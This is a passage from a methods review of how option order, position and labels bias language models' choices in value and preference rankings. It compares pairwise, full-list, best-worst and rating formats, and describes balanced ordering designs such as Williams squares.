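When two options are identical, only position and label can affect which one a model chooses. Buchanan and Foster tested this case on twelve models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine of them gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Replacing A and B with random labels did not meaningfully change the results, which suggests that position mattered more than the letter. This is an example of position lock, and it does no harm when the options are identical. Buchanan and Foster also write in their main text that models show position bias only between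 identical portfolios, so it has no economic consequence, but this contradicts the 14% rate they report for real trade-offs.

Whether a choice is close depends on the size of the model's position effect as well as on the items. By this standard, most of the moral comparisons seem to have been close for Gemini and Grok. A high probability in one order doesn't prove that a preference is strong. With the order reversed, Grok gave the winner a probability of at least 0.9 in all 21 pairs of the most severe block, but the resulting ranking was almost the opposite of its ranking in the original order. A researcher needs results from both orders to tell a strong preference from a strong position effect.

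A single number also oversimplifies the position effect, since Qwen3 8B favoured the first option on one selection of investment pairs and the second on another. When one option is plainly better, the model can choose by comparing two numbers. Questions about honesty and kindness can't be settled that way, so the rates for trade-offs and near-ties are more relevant, though the rates for values may not be exactly 14% or 42%.

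Buchanan and Foster also tested reasoning by telling four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their thinking before choosing. The position effect grew in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. The models' preferences became sharper too, but by less than the position effect grew. These were small models prompted to explain themselves, and models trained to reason at length could behave differently, so the results don't settle the question Wasson and colleagues left open.

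### Which places in a ranking survive

If presentation order decides only close calls, items that are far apart in a ranking should keep their relative positions. The top item is far ahead of most of the others, while an item in the middle usually has close neighbours on both sides. Changing the presentation order can therefore rearrange the middle of a ranking but leave the top and bottom in place. The 1984 survey about desirable qualities in a child fits this pattern.

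The more stable moral rankings fit this pattern too. Across the nine GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek cases with a ranking in both orders, 13 pairs of principles changed order. Twelve of these pairs were next to each other in the original ranking, and the other was two places apart. This is partly a mathematical necessity, since two rankings that disagree on only one pair must disagree on neighbours. But some of the changes were at the very top, so an item reliably stays first only if it is well ahead of the second. In GPT-5.2's fifth block, whipping a pony (physical care) ranked first in one order and having sex with a frozen chicken (sanctity) ranked first in the other.

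In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms on a traveller's behalf. The rooms, presented in 240 pairs, varied in price and in features such as the view, the floor and access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much extra it would pay per night for each feature, then repeated the experiment with the two rooms in every pair swapped. The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars for the five features that a room either has or lacks, with the original order first.

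| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 → 1,529 | 1,349 → 1,473 | 849 → 725 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 → 1,234 | 712 → 747 | 439 → 403 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 → 1,259 | 377 → 378 | 128 → 190 |
| Harbour view | 511 → 193 | 116 → 365 | 264 → 241 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 → 517 | 304 → 211 | 165 → 157 |

Club access ranked first for every model in both orders. Lower in the rankings, the view and the minibar switched ranks for Llama and GPT-4o, and the smartphone and the minibar switched ranks for Gemini. The refundable booking and the smartphone, which were second and third, also switched for Llama. Some of these changes may be estimation error. For example, GPT-4o's value for the view wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the first run.

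In the same estimates, being the second room had about the same effect on Llama's choices as adding HK$960 to the nightly price in the original order and HK$660 in the swapped order. These amounts are more than the estimated value of the view or the minibar for Llama, but less than that of club access. Gemini's choices also favoured the first room, but the effect was equivalent to only about HK$100 to HK$150.

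Club access still ranked first after the order was swapped, but that ranking may depend on the prompt's wording, which described the club at some length. When Reusens and colleagues cut the mention of breakfast and cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell to HK$864, well below its value of HK$1,616 for a refundable booking in the original prompt. An order check can't detect this effect of wording, because the long description moves with the item.

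These three models are also a favourable selection, because Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller ones, partly for consistently picking the first room whatever it offered. When position outweighs every difference between the items, as it did in those smaller models, changing the order can change any part of the ranking. In the moral comparisons, the violation of physical care came last in four rankings after the swap and in none in the original order.

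### Conclusions that held in both orders

A study can find order effects throughout its data and still reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on them. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations, each a model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. The models chose between two written responses to a situation, labeled A and B. They saw every pair in both orders, so a model with no position effect would choose A half the time.

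Eighteen configurations gave enough valid answers for this test, and all 18 chose A at a rate that differed from one half by a statistically significant amount. Ten leaned towards A and eight away from it, with rates ranging from about 39% to 66%. A model that picks the same response in both orders answers A once and B once, so a rate of 66% means that the model answered A both times in at least 31% of pairs. The median lean was only 2 percentage points, largely because leans in opposite directions cancel out. A single model with no overall lean could also have a large order effect if it answered A both times in some pairs and B both times in others.

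Chetvergov and colleagues also had each model write its own response to a situation. Later, they asked it to choose between that response and each of the ready-made ones, again in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own response both times, −1 if it chose the other one both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 qualifying configurations preferred their own responses, with average scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. To score 0.79, a model must choose its own response in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons, so order can't explain the result. The preference may not concern values, though, since a model could favour its own writing style.

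Before choosing between pairs of responses, the models rated each response alone. In ten configurations, these ratings reliably predicted the later choices across all four collections of situations. The models typically chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the choices reflected something about the responses as well as their positions.

Some study designs offer partial protection against order bias without an order test. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures in which one group's answers made up 0% to 100% of the data, in ten-point steps. Among the model's answers that matched either group's, they then calculated the share that matched that group's,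 which they called an agreement score. When the models directly answered questions covered in training, all of them leaned further towards the better-represented group than the training mixture did. Reasoning before answering reduced this effect.

Liu and colleagues report that the amplification persisted with other random seeds and prompt templates. The main text describes no test that reorders the answer options, and changing the template doesn't replace such a test. Still, a fixed bias toward early or late options is unlikely to explain the main result. Eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, had agreement scores for Democrats ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. If they were all given the options in the same order, a shared position bias would favor the same options in every version and couldn't produce such a range.

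Scores near the middle are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as equal alignment with both groups, but a model that always chose the first option could also score about 0.5 over many questions, because it would match whichever group's majority answer was listed first. Comparisons between different developers' models are also more vulnerable to position bias, because those models may not share the same bias.

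## Choosing between a full list, pairs and small sets

A prompt for ranking values can ask the model to rank the whole list, choose between two items, name the best item in a small set, name both the best and the worst, or rate one item with no others in view. Early studies of values gave models questionnaires with rating scales, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts that the results changed with the response format, the order of the questions and the order of the answer options. Later studies used forced choices between pairs, partly because models struggle to use an absolute scale consistently. However, comparing pairs takes many more calls to the model and has position effects of its own.

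### What it costs to rank 20 values

Ranking 20 values as a full list takes one call, meaning one prompt and one answer. Asking about every pair in both orders takes 20 × 19 = 380 calls.

| Format | Calls, one order | Calls, positions balanced | Pairs ordered by one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1 | 20 | 190 |
| Best of the list, remove it, repeat | 19 | 380 | up to 19 |
| All pairs | 190 | 380 | 1 |
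| Best of four | 40 | 160 | 3 |
| Best and worst of four | 40 | 160 | 5 |
| Separate ratings | 20 | 20 | none directly |

The balanced column assumes 20 orders for the full list, so that each value stands once in each place, and four orders for each set of four. The sets assume that every value appears in eight of them, since 20 × 8 / 4 = 40. (Which orders to run is a separate decision.)

Cost depends on the length of the prompts as well as the number of calls. The 380 pair prompts contain 760 item descriptions and the 20 full lists contain 400, so the gap in text is much smaller than the gap in calls. The amount of text matters little for one-word values, but it matters for paragraph-long dilemmas or when a study tests a dozen models with ten repetitions each.

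The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. *Utility Engineering* had 500 outcomes, and judging every pair in both orders would have taken 249,500 calls per model, so it sampled the pairs expected to be most informative. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a simpler rule of about 30 judgments per option, with each pair judged in both orders. With more than 31 options, this takes fewer calls than judging every pair in both orders. For 200 options, it takes about 6,000 calls instead of 39,800.

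Ranking with a sorting algorithm takes even less compute. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, ranks 20 items with at most 69 comparisons, or 138 if the researcher asks each one in both orders. But it assumes that the model's choices contain no cycles and doesn't test for them. If position decides an early comparison, later steps build on that mistake.

### Full lists

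A full list is the only format that forces the model to trade every item off against every other in a single answer. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority. Comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 19,460 calls per ranking. They ran each model ten times at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are).

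Some models repeated their rankings much more consistently than others. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. GPT-5.1's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.48 even at temperature 0, where answers should hardly vary, while two Qwen3 models scored 1.00 at both temperatures.

A model that copied the list would also score 1.00, unless the researchers shuffled the statements between runs. The main text mentions no shuffling, and none of the four robustness checks it describes changes the order of the statements. One check changed the wording of the prompt for GPT-5.1, and the average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0. Noise explains some of the low correlation, since each average came from three runs. But individual runs with the same wording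 correlated at 0.48, so the two averages should still correlate at roughly 0.7 if the wording made no difference.

Position can affect every rank in a full list. When the order of 30 films was reversed, the two rankings agreed at a tau of only 0.47, which suggests that long lists are not safe from position bias. A full list also can't reveal cycles, because the model returns a ranking even if its answers to the separate pairs would contradict each other. Sorting the ranked statements into groups helps with long lists, because two neighbours that swap places usually stay in the same group. Zheng and colleagues used nine groups, from the top 8 to the bottom 8, with 28 in the middle.

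Selecting items from a list is easier for a model than ranking them all. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a list of 200 possible constraints on a story and had them pick 20, with the list in a new random order for every run. Over 2,880 runs, the models picked constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events. Position is unlikely to explain this difference, because each group contained 50 constraints scattered at random through the list. The design gives weaker evidence about any single constraint, because each combination of model and instruction had 160 runs in this part of the study, fewer than the 200 positions a constraint could occupy.

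### Pairs

Swapping two items makes a position effect easy to detect, but it doesn't make the effect small. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two job candidates and the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared only options from the same level. They ran 768 résumé comparisons per model at each temperature, covering four professions and both orders, and repeated each colour comparison 50 times in each order.

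When choosing colours at temperature 0, all three models picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. The effect was only slightly weaker with résumés. When the candidates were the same gender, the one in the favoured position won 94% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 89% for Llama 3 8B and 88% for Claude 3 Haiku.

The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which they switched varied by model and task. For colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option at the top two levels, Claude 3 Haiku only at the highest and Llama 3 8B at the top three. For résumés, Llama 3 8B switched after the second level and the other two models after the first. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training, overrating options above it and underrating those below.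 They acknowledge that this doesn't explain their results for sets of three.

If the pattern carries over to values, a model's position bias could reverse when it compares moral violations instead of virtues, such as honesty and kindness. A researcher who measured the bias on one kind of item and assumed it held for the other would then get its direction wrong.

Yin and colleagues deliberately chose colour pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either colour, so the 98% figure applies to near-ties and not to pairs in general. They also asked whether position merely settles ties or overturns real preferences, and they gave an example of how it can overturn them. In the example, a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, it always picks the first option, so *a* and *b* look tied. When a random amount between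 −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's score, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it does, which reveals the preference for *b*. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, a significant preference appeared in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and colour level. In those cases, a model at temperature 0 would choose the option it likes less whenever that option is in the favoured position.

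These are small models from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), launched a benchmark in April in which models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story, then judge them again in the opposite order. Among pairs where a model made a clear choice both times, the median model reversed its choice in 45%. GPT-5.4 had the highest reversal rate, at 66%, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest, at 20%, but MiMo made a clear choice in only 55% of the pairs.

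The versions are nearly identical, and a judge that guessed at random would reverse itself half the time, so a 45% reversal rate could come largely from guessing. The better evidence of a position effect is that the models picked the first story 63% of the time on average, and that GPT-5.4 reversed itself more often than guessing should produce. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested for randomness by repeating its comparisons and found that judgments were highly consistent across repetitions.

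The direction of the bias is no more settled for pairs than for lists. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time overall. Abstract labels reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the letter B accounts for part of it but probably not all.

Pairs also force a choice that the model might otherwise decline to make. When *Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" to abstract questions about two values, between 48% and 100% of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. The remaining choices seem to have been more meaningful. For one large Llama model, the ranking from forced answers correlated at about 0.2 with its choices in concrete dilemmas, while the ranking without the neutral answers correlated at about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers can therefore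 improve the ranking, but it leaves fewer choices to build one from, and too few if nearly every answer is neutral.

### Best of a set, and best and worst

Position can affect choices differently in a set of three than in a pair. Yin and colleagues also ran 960 résumé comparisons with three candidates, in all six orders, and found a bias towards the middle candidate. GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle candidate at three of the four levels of quality. When the models chose among three colours at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one at the second-lowest level, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time at the lowest. At the second-highest level, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour and chose the first and last equally often. Reversing a set of three leaves the middle item in place, so testing only one order and its reverse would not have revealed GPT-4o-mini's bias towards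 the middle.

Larger sets don't necessarily produce stronger position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models ten answers to choose from, each reflecting the values of a different cultural region, and rotated the answers through all ten positions. When the models chose the Confucian Asian answer, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. This bias is mild, but the figure pools all 17 models, which could hide opposite biases in different models.

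Another weakness of sets is that the other members can influence the choice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that adding a third candidate who should make no difference can change how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose one of the other two. The order of the three also mattered. With the nursing candidates in one order, changing the irrelevant alternative moved GPT-4's probability of choosing a particular candidate from near zero to almost one. Researchers who use small sets should therefore vary both which items appear together and their order.

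Asking for the worst item as well as the best, which survey researchers call best-worst scaling, gives more information about each set. Suppose a model sees honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom and names honesty as most important and freedom as least. Honesty then ranks above the other three, and kindness and fairness both rank above freedom. This gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except kindness and fairness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, recommended the method for human annotators, who have trouble using a rating scale consistently.

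The scoring is simple. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had language models compare old survey texts about animals in sets of four and gave each text the score

*s* = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

Each text appeared eight times across the 40 sets, so the scores run from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/8. That allows at most 17 different scores for 20 values, so some values will probably tie.

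A model that always picks the first item as best and the last as worst would turn an alphabetical list into an alphabetical ranking. The researcher can prevent this without extra calls by arranging the 40 sets so that each value appears twice in each of the four positions. Such a model would then pick every value as best twice and as worst twice, so all values would score 0. But if each set runs in only one order, the researcher can't tell which answers would have changed in a different order. Running each set in four orders shows this but takes 160 calls.

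There is little direct evidence on how strongly position affects best-worst answers about values. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' search experiment, in which asking for both the best and the worst passage did not prevent order effects.

### Separate ratings

A prompt with only one item has no list order. In *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, models rate one activity at a time from 0 to 100, answering questions such as "How much would you personally enjoy this activity?" Rating twenty items this way takes 20 calls, and adding another takes one more call, instead of the 40 needed to pair it with each of the others in both orders.

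Rating items individually avoids bias from their order only if each item has its own prompt. In Mazur's benchmark, models rated two stories while comparing them, and the story in first position gained an average of 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale can also introduce position bias, because the possible scores are themselves a list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that reversing a response scale changed average survey answers considerably, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports position bias in ratings that use a rubric. If one prompt asks for ratings on several criteria, their order matters too. In the tests Padolsey reports, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. One item scored 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on an equivalent scale from A to E, a larger difference than many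 order effects.

The main drawback of scoring values separately is that the model doesn't have to trade them off against each other. It can give honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom 95 each. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models tied written responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. Four open models gave both responses the same score, on a scale from 1 to 7, in 85% to 93% of cases. When the models compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

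Ties were the right answer there, but the pairwise judgments favoured whichever response sounded more confident, wordy or flattering. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the response a model had rejected in one of these styles. This changed the model's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. The researchers had run each pair in both orders and combined the results, so order doesn't explain the difference. Comparing two things side by side seems to magnify small differences, whether or not they matter.

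Padolsey recommends separate scores for ranking tasks, partly for reasons like these. This is good advice for judging the quality of an answer, where a rubric can define a 5, but weaker advice for ranking values. A model may rate nearly every widely shared value highly, and the ratings then suppress the small differences that make up most of what a ranking is meant to show. Scores also drift, as *From Weights to Words* notes, so an 80 for one item may not mean quite the same as an 80 for another.

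### When ratings and comparisons disagree

If a model had one stable set of preferences, rating items separately and comparing them directly would produce the same ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking for both kinds of answer in money, which put them on the same scale. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In one prompt, they asked for the most that person would pay for a single item. In another, they presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

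Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $380 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $220 and $320. X leaves a surplus of $80 and Y a surplus of $60, so the model should answer that Y has to become $20 cheaper to match X. If it instead answers that Y could cost $15 more, its direct comparison favours Y, which contradicts its separate estimates.

Ford and colleagues made 48 such checks per model, collecting 15 answers to each question to average out randomness. The two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of the checks, depending on the model. They produced clear preferences for opposite offers in 2% to 12.5%. The format therefore changed the size of a preference much more often than its direction. This is fairly reassuring for studies that report only a ranking, but not for those that report how much more a model values one thing than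 another.

The experiment concerns a described customer's preferences rather than the model's own, and it can't show which format is closer to what that customer wants. Order may also explain part of the disagreement, because Ford and colleagues presented each pair of offers in only one order. Any advantage from being listed second would affect the comparison but not the separate prices.

Broad patterns may change less between formats than individual choices. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 workplace scenarios. The model first chose one of three ways to handle emotions, then rated each from 1 to 5. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats, and every significant correlation kept its direction. However, the study tested only one model, and correlations across 50 characters can stay stable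 even when many individual choices change.

### Matching the format to the study

For up to about 20 values, comparing every pair in both orders is usually the best design if you can make enough calls, which for 20 values means 380 per model. It is the only one of these formats that shows, for each pair, whether the winner depends on position, and it can also reveal cycles. With 20 values, twelve models and ten repetitions, pairs need 45,600 calls, while full lists in 20 orders need 2,400.

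For roughly 20 to 100 items, best-worst sets of four or a sample of pairs give most of the information that comparing every pair would, with fewer queries. For hundreds of items, showing the full list in many different orders is often the only practical way to make the model weigh all the items against each other at once, and it is safer to report the results as broad groups than as exact ranks. A study that only needs the model's favourite can ask it to pick the best item from a set. This format also suits a model that will later choose from a menu, because the study then measures the same kind of choice.

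Separate ratings are suited to measuring how strongly a model endorses a value, or whether it endorses it at all. A ranking cannot show this, because a model could dislike everything on a list and still rank it. Ratings can also help check a ranking, but the results from Ford and colleagues are a reason not to combine ratings and comparisons into one score.

Researchers can also use the formats in sequence. With 20 values, they could run the full list in 20 orders, average the ranks, and then ask about each of the 19 neighbouring pairs in both orders. This takes 58 calls, compared with 380 for asking about every pair in both orders, and it uses the pairwise questions where position is most likely to decide the answer. It would miss a value that the lists had ranked far from its proper place, so it is worth adding a few pairs that are further apart in the ranking.

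## Choosing which presentation orders to run

Four values have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so most studies run only a few. A good small set can balance how often each value appears in each position, which value in a pair comes first, and which values are next to each other.

### Four values in a handful of orders

Cyclic rotation moves the first item to the end each time. For honesty (A), kindness (B), fairness (C) and freedom (D), it gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The letters are shorthand and don't appear in the prompt. Each value appears once in each position, but honesty comes before kindness in three of the four orders. The same is true of kindness and fairness, fairness and freedom, and freedom and honesty. A model that copies the list would therefore appear to prefer the first value in each of these pairs 75% of the time. The four average ranks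 would be equal, as they should be, but the pairwise results would form a cycle that comes entirely from the design.

Adding the four reversals, DCBA, ADCB, BADC and CBAD, fixes this. Honesty then comes before kindness in four of the eight orders, and the same holds for every other pair. Adjacency is still unbalanced, because honesty and fairness never appear next to each other.

An option that takes fewer runs is to use only ABCD and its reverse, DCBA. Each item in a pair then comes first once, but honesty and freedom are always at the ends and kindness and fairness always in the middle. Averaging the two orders cancels an advantage that falls in equal steps from the first place to the last, but it doesn't reduce an advantage for both ends or for the middle. If only the first place has an advantage, honesty and freedom each get it once and the other two never do. *One Bias Score, Two Factors*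 (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) estimated the letter preferences of open-weight models on four-option questions and found that, on average, about half of a preference's spread remains after this kind of mirroring. Running one order and its reverse is therefore a useful way to check for order bias, but it corrects the bias only weakly.

A Williams square, which the statistician E. J. Williams described in 1949, balances position, precedence and adjacency for four values in four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each value appears once in each position, comes before each other value twice, and directly follows each other value once. Precedence balances because the third and fourth orders are the first and second reversed.

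| Design for four values | Orders | Position | Which comes first | Immediate neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reverse | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Rotations | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Rotations and their reversals | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Williams square | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| All orders | 24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Random orders | any number | on average | on average | on average |

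The square is easy to build for any even number of items *n*. If the items are numbered 1 to *n*, the first order is 1, 2, *n*, 3, *n* − 1 and so on, alternating after the 1 between the lowest and highest numbers left. For six items, this gives 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Each further order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with *n* + 1 becoming 1. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) notes that an odd number of items needs two squares, so five values need ten orders. The R package crossdes generates these squares, and *edibble* (2023) uses it to plan a study in which raters judge ten Japanese compositions.

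Even a Williams square doesn't balance how far apart the values are. In the four orders above, honesty and kindness are always one or two places apart, while honesty and fairness are one or three places apart. Twelve well-chosen orders can put every pair of values in every pair of positions exactly once. In *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, Peng, Mukerjee and Lin (2018) studied experiments where the result depends on which of two components comes first, and perhaps on the distance between them. They proved that using all orders equally often is optimal by many criteria, and they constructed smaller sets of orders that are also optimal.

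The evidence that neighbours matter comes from prompts in which a model judges items one after another. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two models were also less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one. When a model returns a single ranking, it hasn't given a verdict on the previous item, so the effect may be weaker or absent. But balancing neighbours requires no extra orders when the number of items is even, so there is little reason to leave it out.

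### Random orders and repeated selection

Random orders don't have to be designed and work for a list of any length, but a small set of them can be badly unbalanced. With four random orders, there is only a 37.5% chance that honesty comes before kindness in exactly two, and a 12.5% chance that it does so in all four or in none. With 100 random orders, honesty usually comes before kindness in 45 to 55 of them.

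Li and Ding split the uncertainty in an item's average rating into a part from randomness in the answers and a part from which orders the researcher happened to draw. A balanced design can reduce only the second part. In simulations with six items, they measured how often the item with the highest average was truly the best, using either a Williams square or random orders. When the simulated judge was sensitive to position, the square raised this rate by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points over random orders with 6, 12 and 18 orders, respectively. When the judge was nearly insensitive, there was no measurable gain. Li and Ding expect the advantage to shrink as lists get longer, because most of the position effect in their data was in the first position, which is a smaller part of a long list.

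Xu and colleagues also found little difference between balanced and random orders. They had six open models score texts on a five-level rubric and varied the order of the levels in the prompt. Scores from ten balanced orders (five rotations and their reversals) and from ten random orders agreed about equally well with human ratings, with no statistically detectable difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Exact balance therefore matters mainly when a researcher can run only a few orders.

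In repeated selection with reshuffling, a form of setwise ranking, the researcher shuffles the remaining items before every choice. With four values, the model picks from a shuffled list of four, then from the other three in a new order, and so on until one is left. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* calls this procedure SGS. SGS builds on the one-at-a-time prompts of Bito and colleagues, who also tried having the model name several items per step. For 20 films, naming five at a time cut the calls to four, but tau between the model's rankings of a list and of the same list reversed fell from 0.72 to 0.61.

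Reshuffling stops one order from influencing every step in the same direction, but it doesn't balance anything exactly within a single run. If a model always picks the first item, reshuffling makes it return a different random ranking in each run instead of the original list, so repeating the procedure reveals the bias. A single run doesn't reveal it, because a random ranking of four values looks as complete as a real one. Early mistakes are also permanent, so a value that wins the first step only because of its position stays at the top. Ranking 25 items takes 25 calls in sequence, while averaging three shuffled lists takes three calls that can run at the same time. In recommendation tests, the extra calls made rankings more consistent, but several balanced full lists are usually a better use of those calls if the study also has to measure position effects.

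### Rotations, random orders and all 24 compared

Ok and colleagues measured how much a small set of orders misses. They gave eight open-weight models four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, with the options in all 24 orders, and took the most probable letter as the answer. They counted the questions for which the chosen option changed at least once, which they call the flip rate.

| Orders | Questions whose answer changed |
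|---|---|
| Four random orders | 35.7% |
| Four rotations | 37.7% |
| All 24 orders | 47.2% |

The rotations missed about a fifth of the questions whose answers depended on order. They found slightly more of these questions than random sets of the same size did, probably because they put every option in every position. The small sets were almost as good as the full set for comparing models. Combinations of model and question set ranked nearly the same by flip rate with the rotations as with all 24 orders (rank correlation 0.997).

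The small sets were less reliable for individual questions. Ok and colleagues compared the rotations with the other sets of four orders that balance position and contain no order together with its reverse. The average flip rate stayed between 37.5% and 38.7%, but about one in ten answers that were stable under the rotations changed under another set. If honesty wins in four balanced orders, it may not win in the other twenty. The comparison leaves out the Williams square because it includes the reverse of each of its orders.

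Balanced positions have another advantage, which matters especially when there are no right answers. If a model chooses honesty in all four rotations, it picks each position once. Any surplus of answers in one position therefore comes from questions where the choice changed. Suppose a model keeps the same choice on 60% of questions and always picks the first option on the other 40%. The first position then gets 0.6 × 25% + 40% = 55% of the answers, and the 30 points above an even share come entirely from the second group. Ok and colleagues proved that, under any position-balanced set of orders, the unevenness of the answers (the standard deviation of the positions' shares) equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the questions that flipped. With random sets of four orders, the two values typically differed by about a sixth, because stable answers were also spread unevenly by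 chance.

The more accurate models flipped less often, so flip rates could be quite different for questions about values, which have no correct answers, but the arithmetic for balancing positions is the same.

### Varying labels separately from positions

When a prompt letters its options from top to bottom, the designs above, like Chauhan's reordering, cancel label bias and position effects together but do not separate them. The same limitation applies to the rotations Ok and colleagues used and to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), in which some models avoided option D.

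For a pair, the researcher can separate letter from position with four prompts instead of two.

| Options as printed | A model that always picks the first | A model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A. honesty, B. kindness | honesty | honesty |
| A. kindness, B. honesty | kindness | kindness |
| B. honesty, A. kindness | honesty | kindness |
| B. kindness, A. honesty | kindness | honesty |

The two models give the same answers in the first two rows, which are the ordinary swap, and opposite answers in the last two. With four values, a researcher can run each order of the Williams square with four rotations of the labels, which takes 16 prompts.

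Another approach is to make the labels uninformative. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that removing the option letters made the models' choices notably more even, while shuffling the letters hardly changed them. Some bias remained without letters, and its size varied with the model and the task. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) describes the evidence against position bias as inconclusive because the results varied widely between models. It also found that models still favoured particular symbols when the letters were replaced with rare symbols that have no natural order, so unfamiliar labels are not necessarily neutral.

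Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put the same dash in front of every option and asked for the full text of the answer instead of a letter. They tested this on 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and one arbitrarily marked correct, so a model without any clues should score 25%. With lettered options and five worked examples in the prompt, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%, because the examples' answers followed a pattern that the models picked up. With dashes and full-text answers, several models fell to nearly 25%, though others stayed near 50%. On real question sets, moving the correct answer around caused about a third as much variance in accuracy as it did with lettered options.

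Value prompts can usually copy this format, since a model can reply "honesty" as easily as "A". The researcher still has to vary the order of the options, because removing the labels doesn't remove the effect of position. If the prompt includes worked examples, the researcher should also vary where the chosen option appears in them. When the options are whole paragraphs, short labels may be unavoidable, and the four-prompt design is safer.

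### Why a higher temperature is no substitute

Raising the temperature makes repeated answers vary more, but it doesn't average out position effects. Temperature divides the log-odds of one answer over another by the same number, whatever produced them, so raising it shrinks the preference and the position effect together. Suppose honesty has an advantage of 0.4 over kindness in log-odds, and being listed first instead of second is worth 0.6. If kindness always comes first, the model favours it by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is a probability of 55%. Doubling the temperature halves this to 0.1, or 52.5%, and lowering it towards zero makes the model choose kindness almost every time. Honesty doesn't come out ahead at any temperature, and drawing more samples in this order only makes the estimate of the biased result more precise.

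Printing honesty first changes the sum to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 in its favour, so it wins 73% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, honesty wins 59% of the time. Sampling is useful once both orders are run, because at temperature 0 the two values would seem tied, as in the example from Yin and colleagues.

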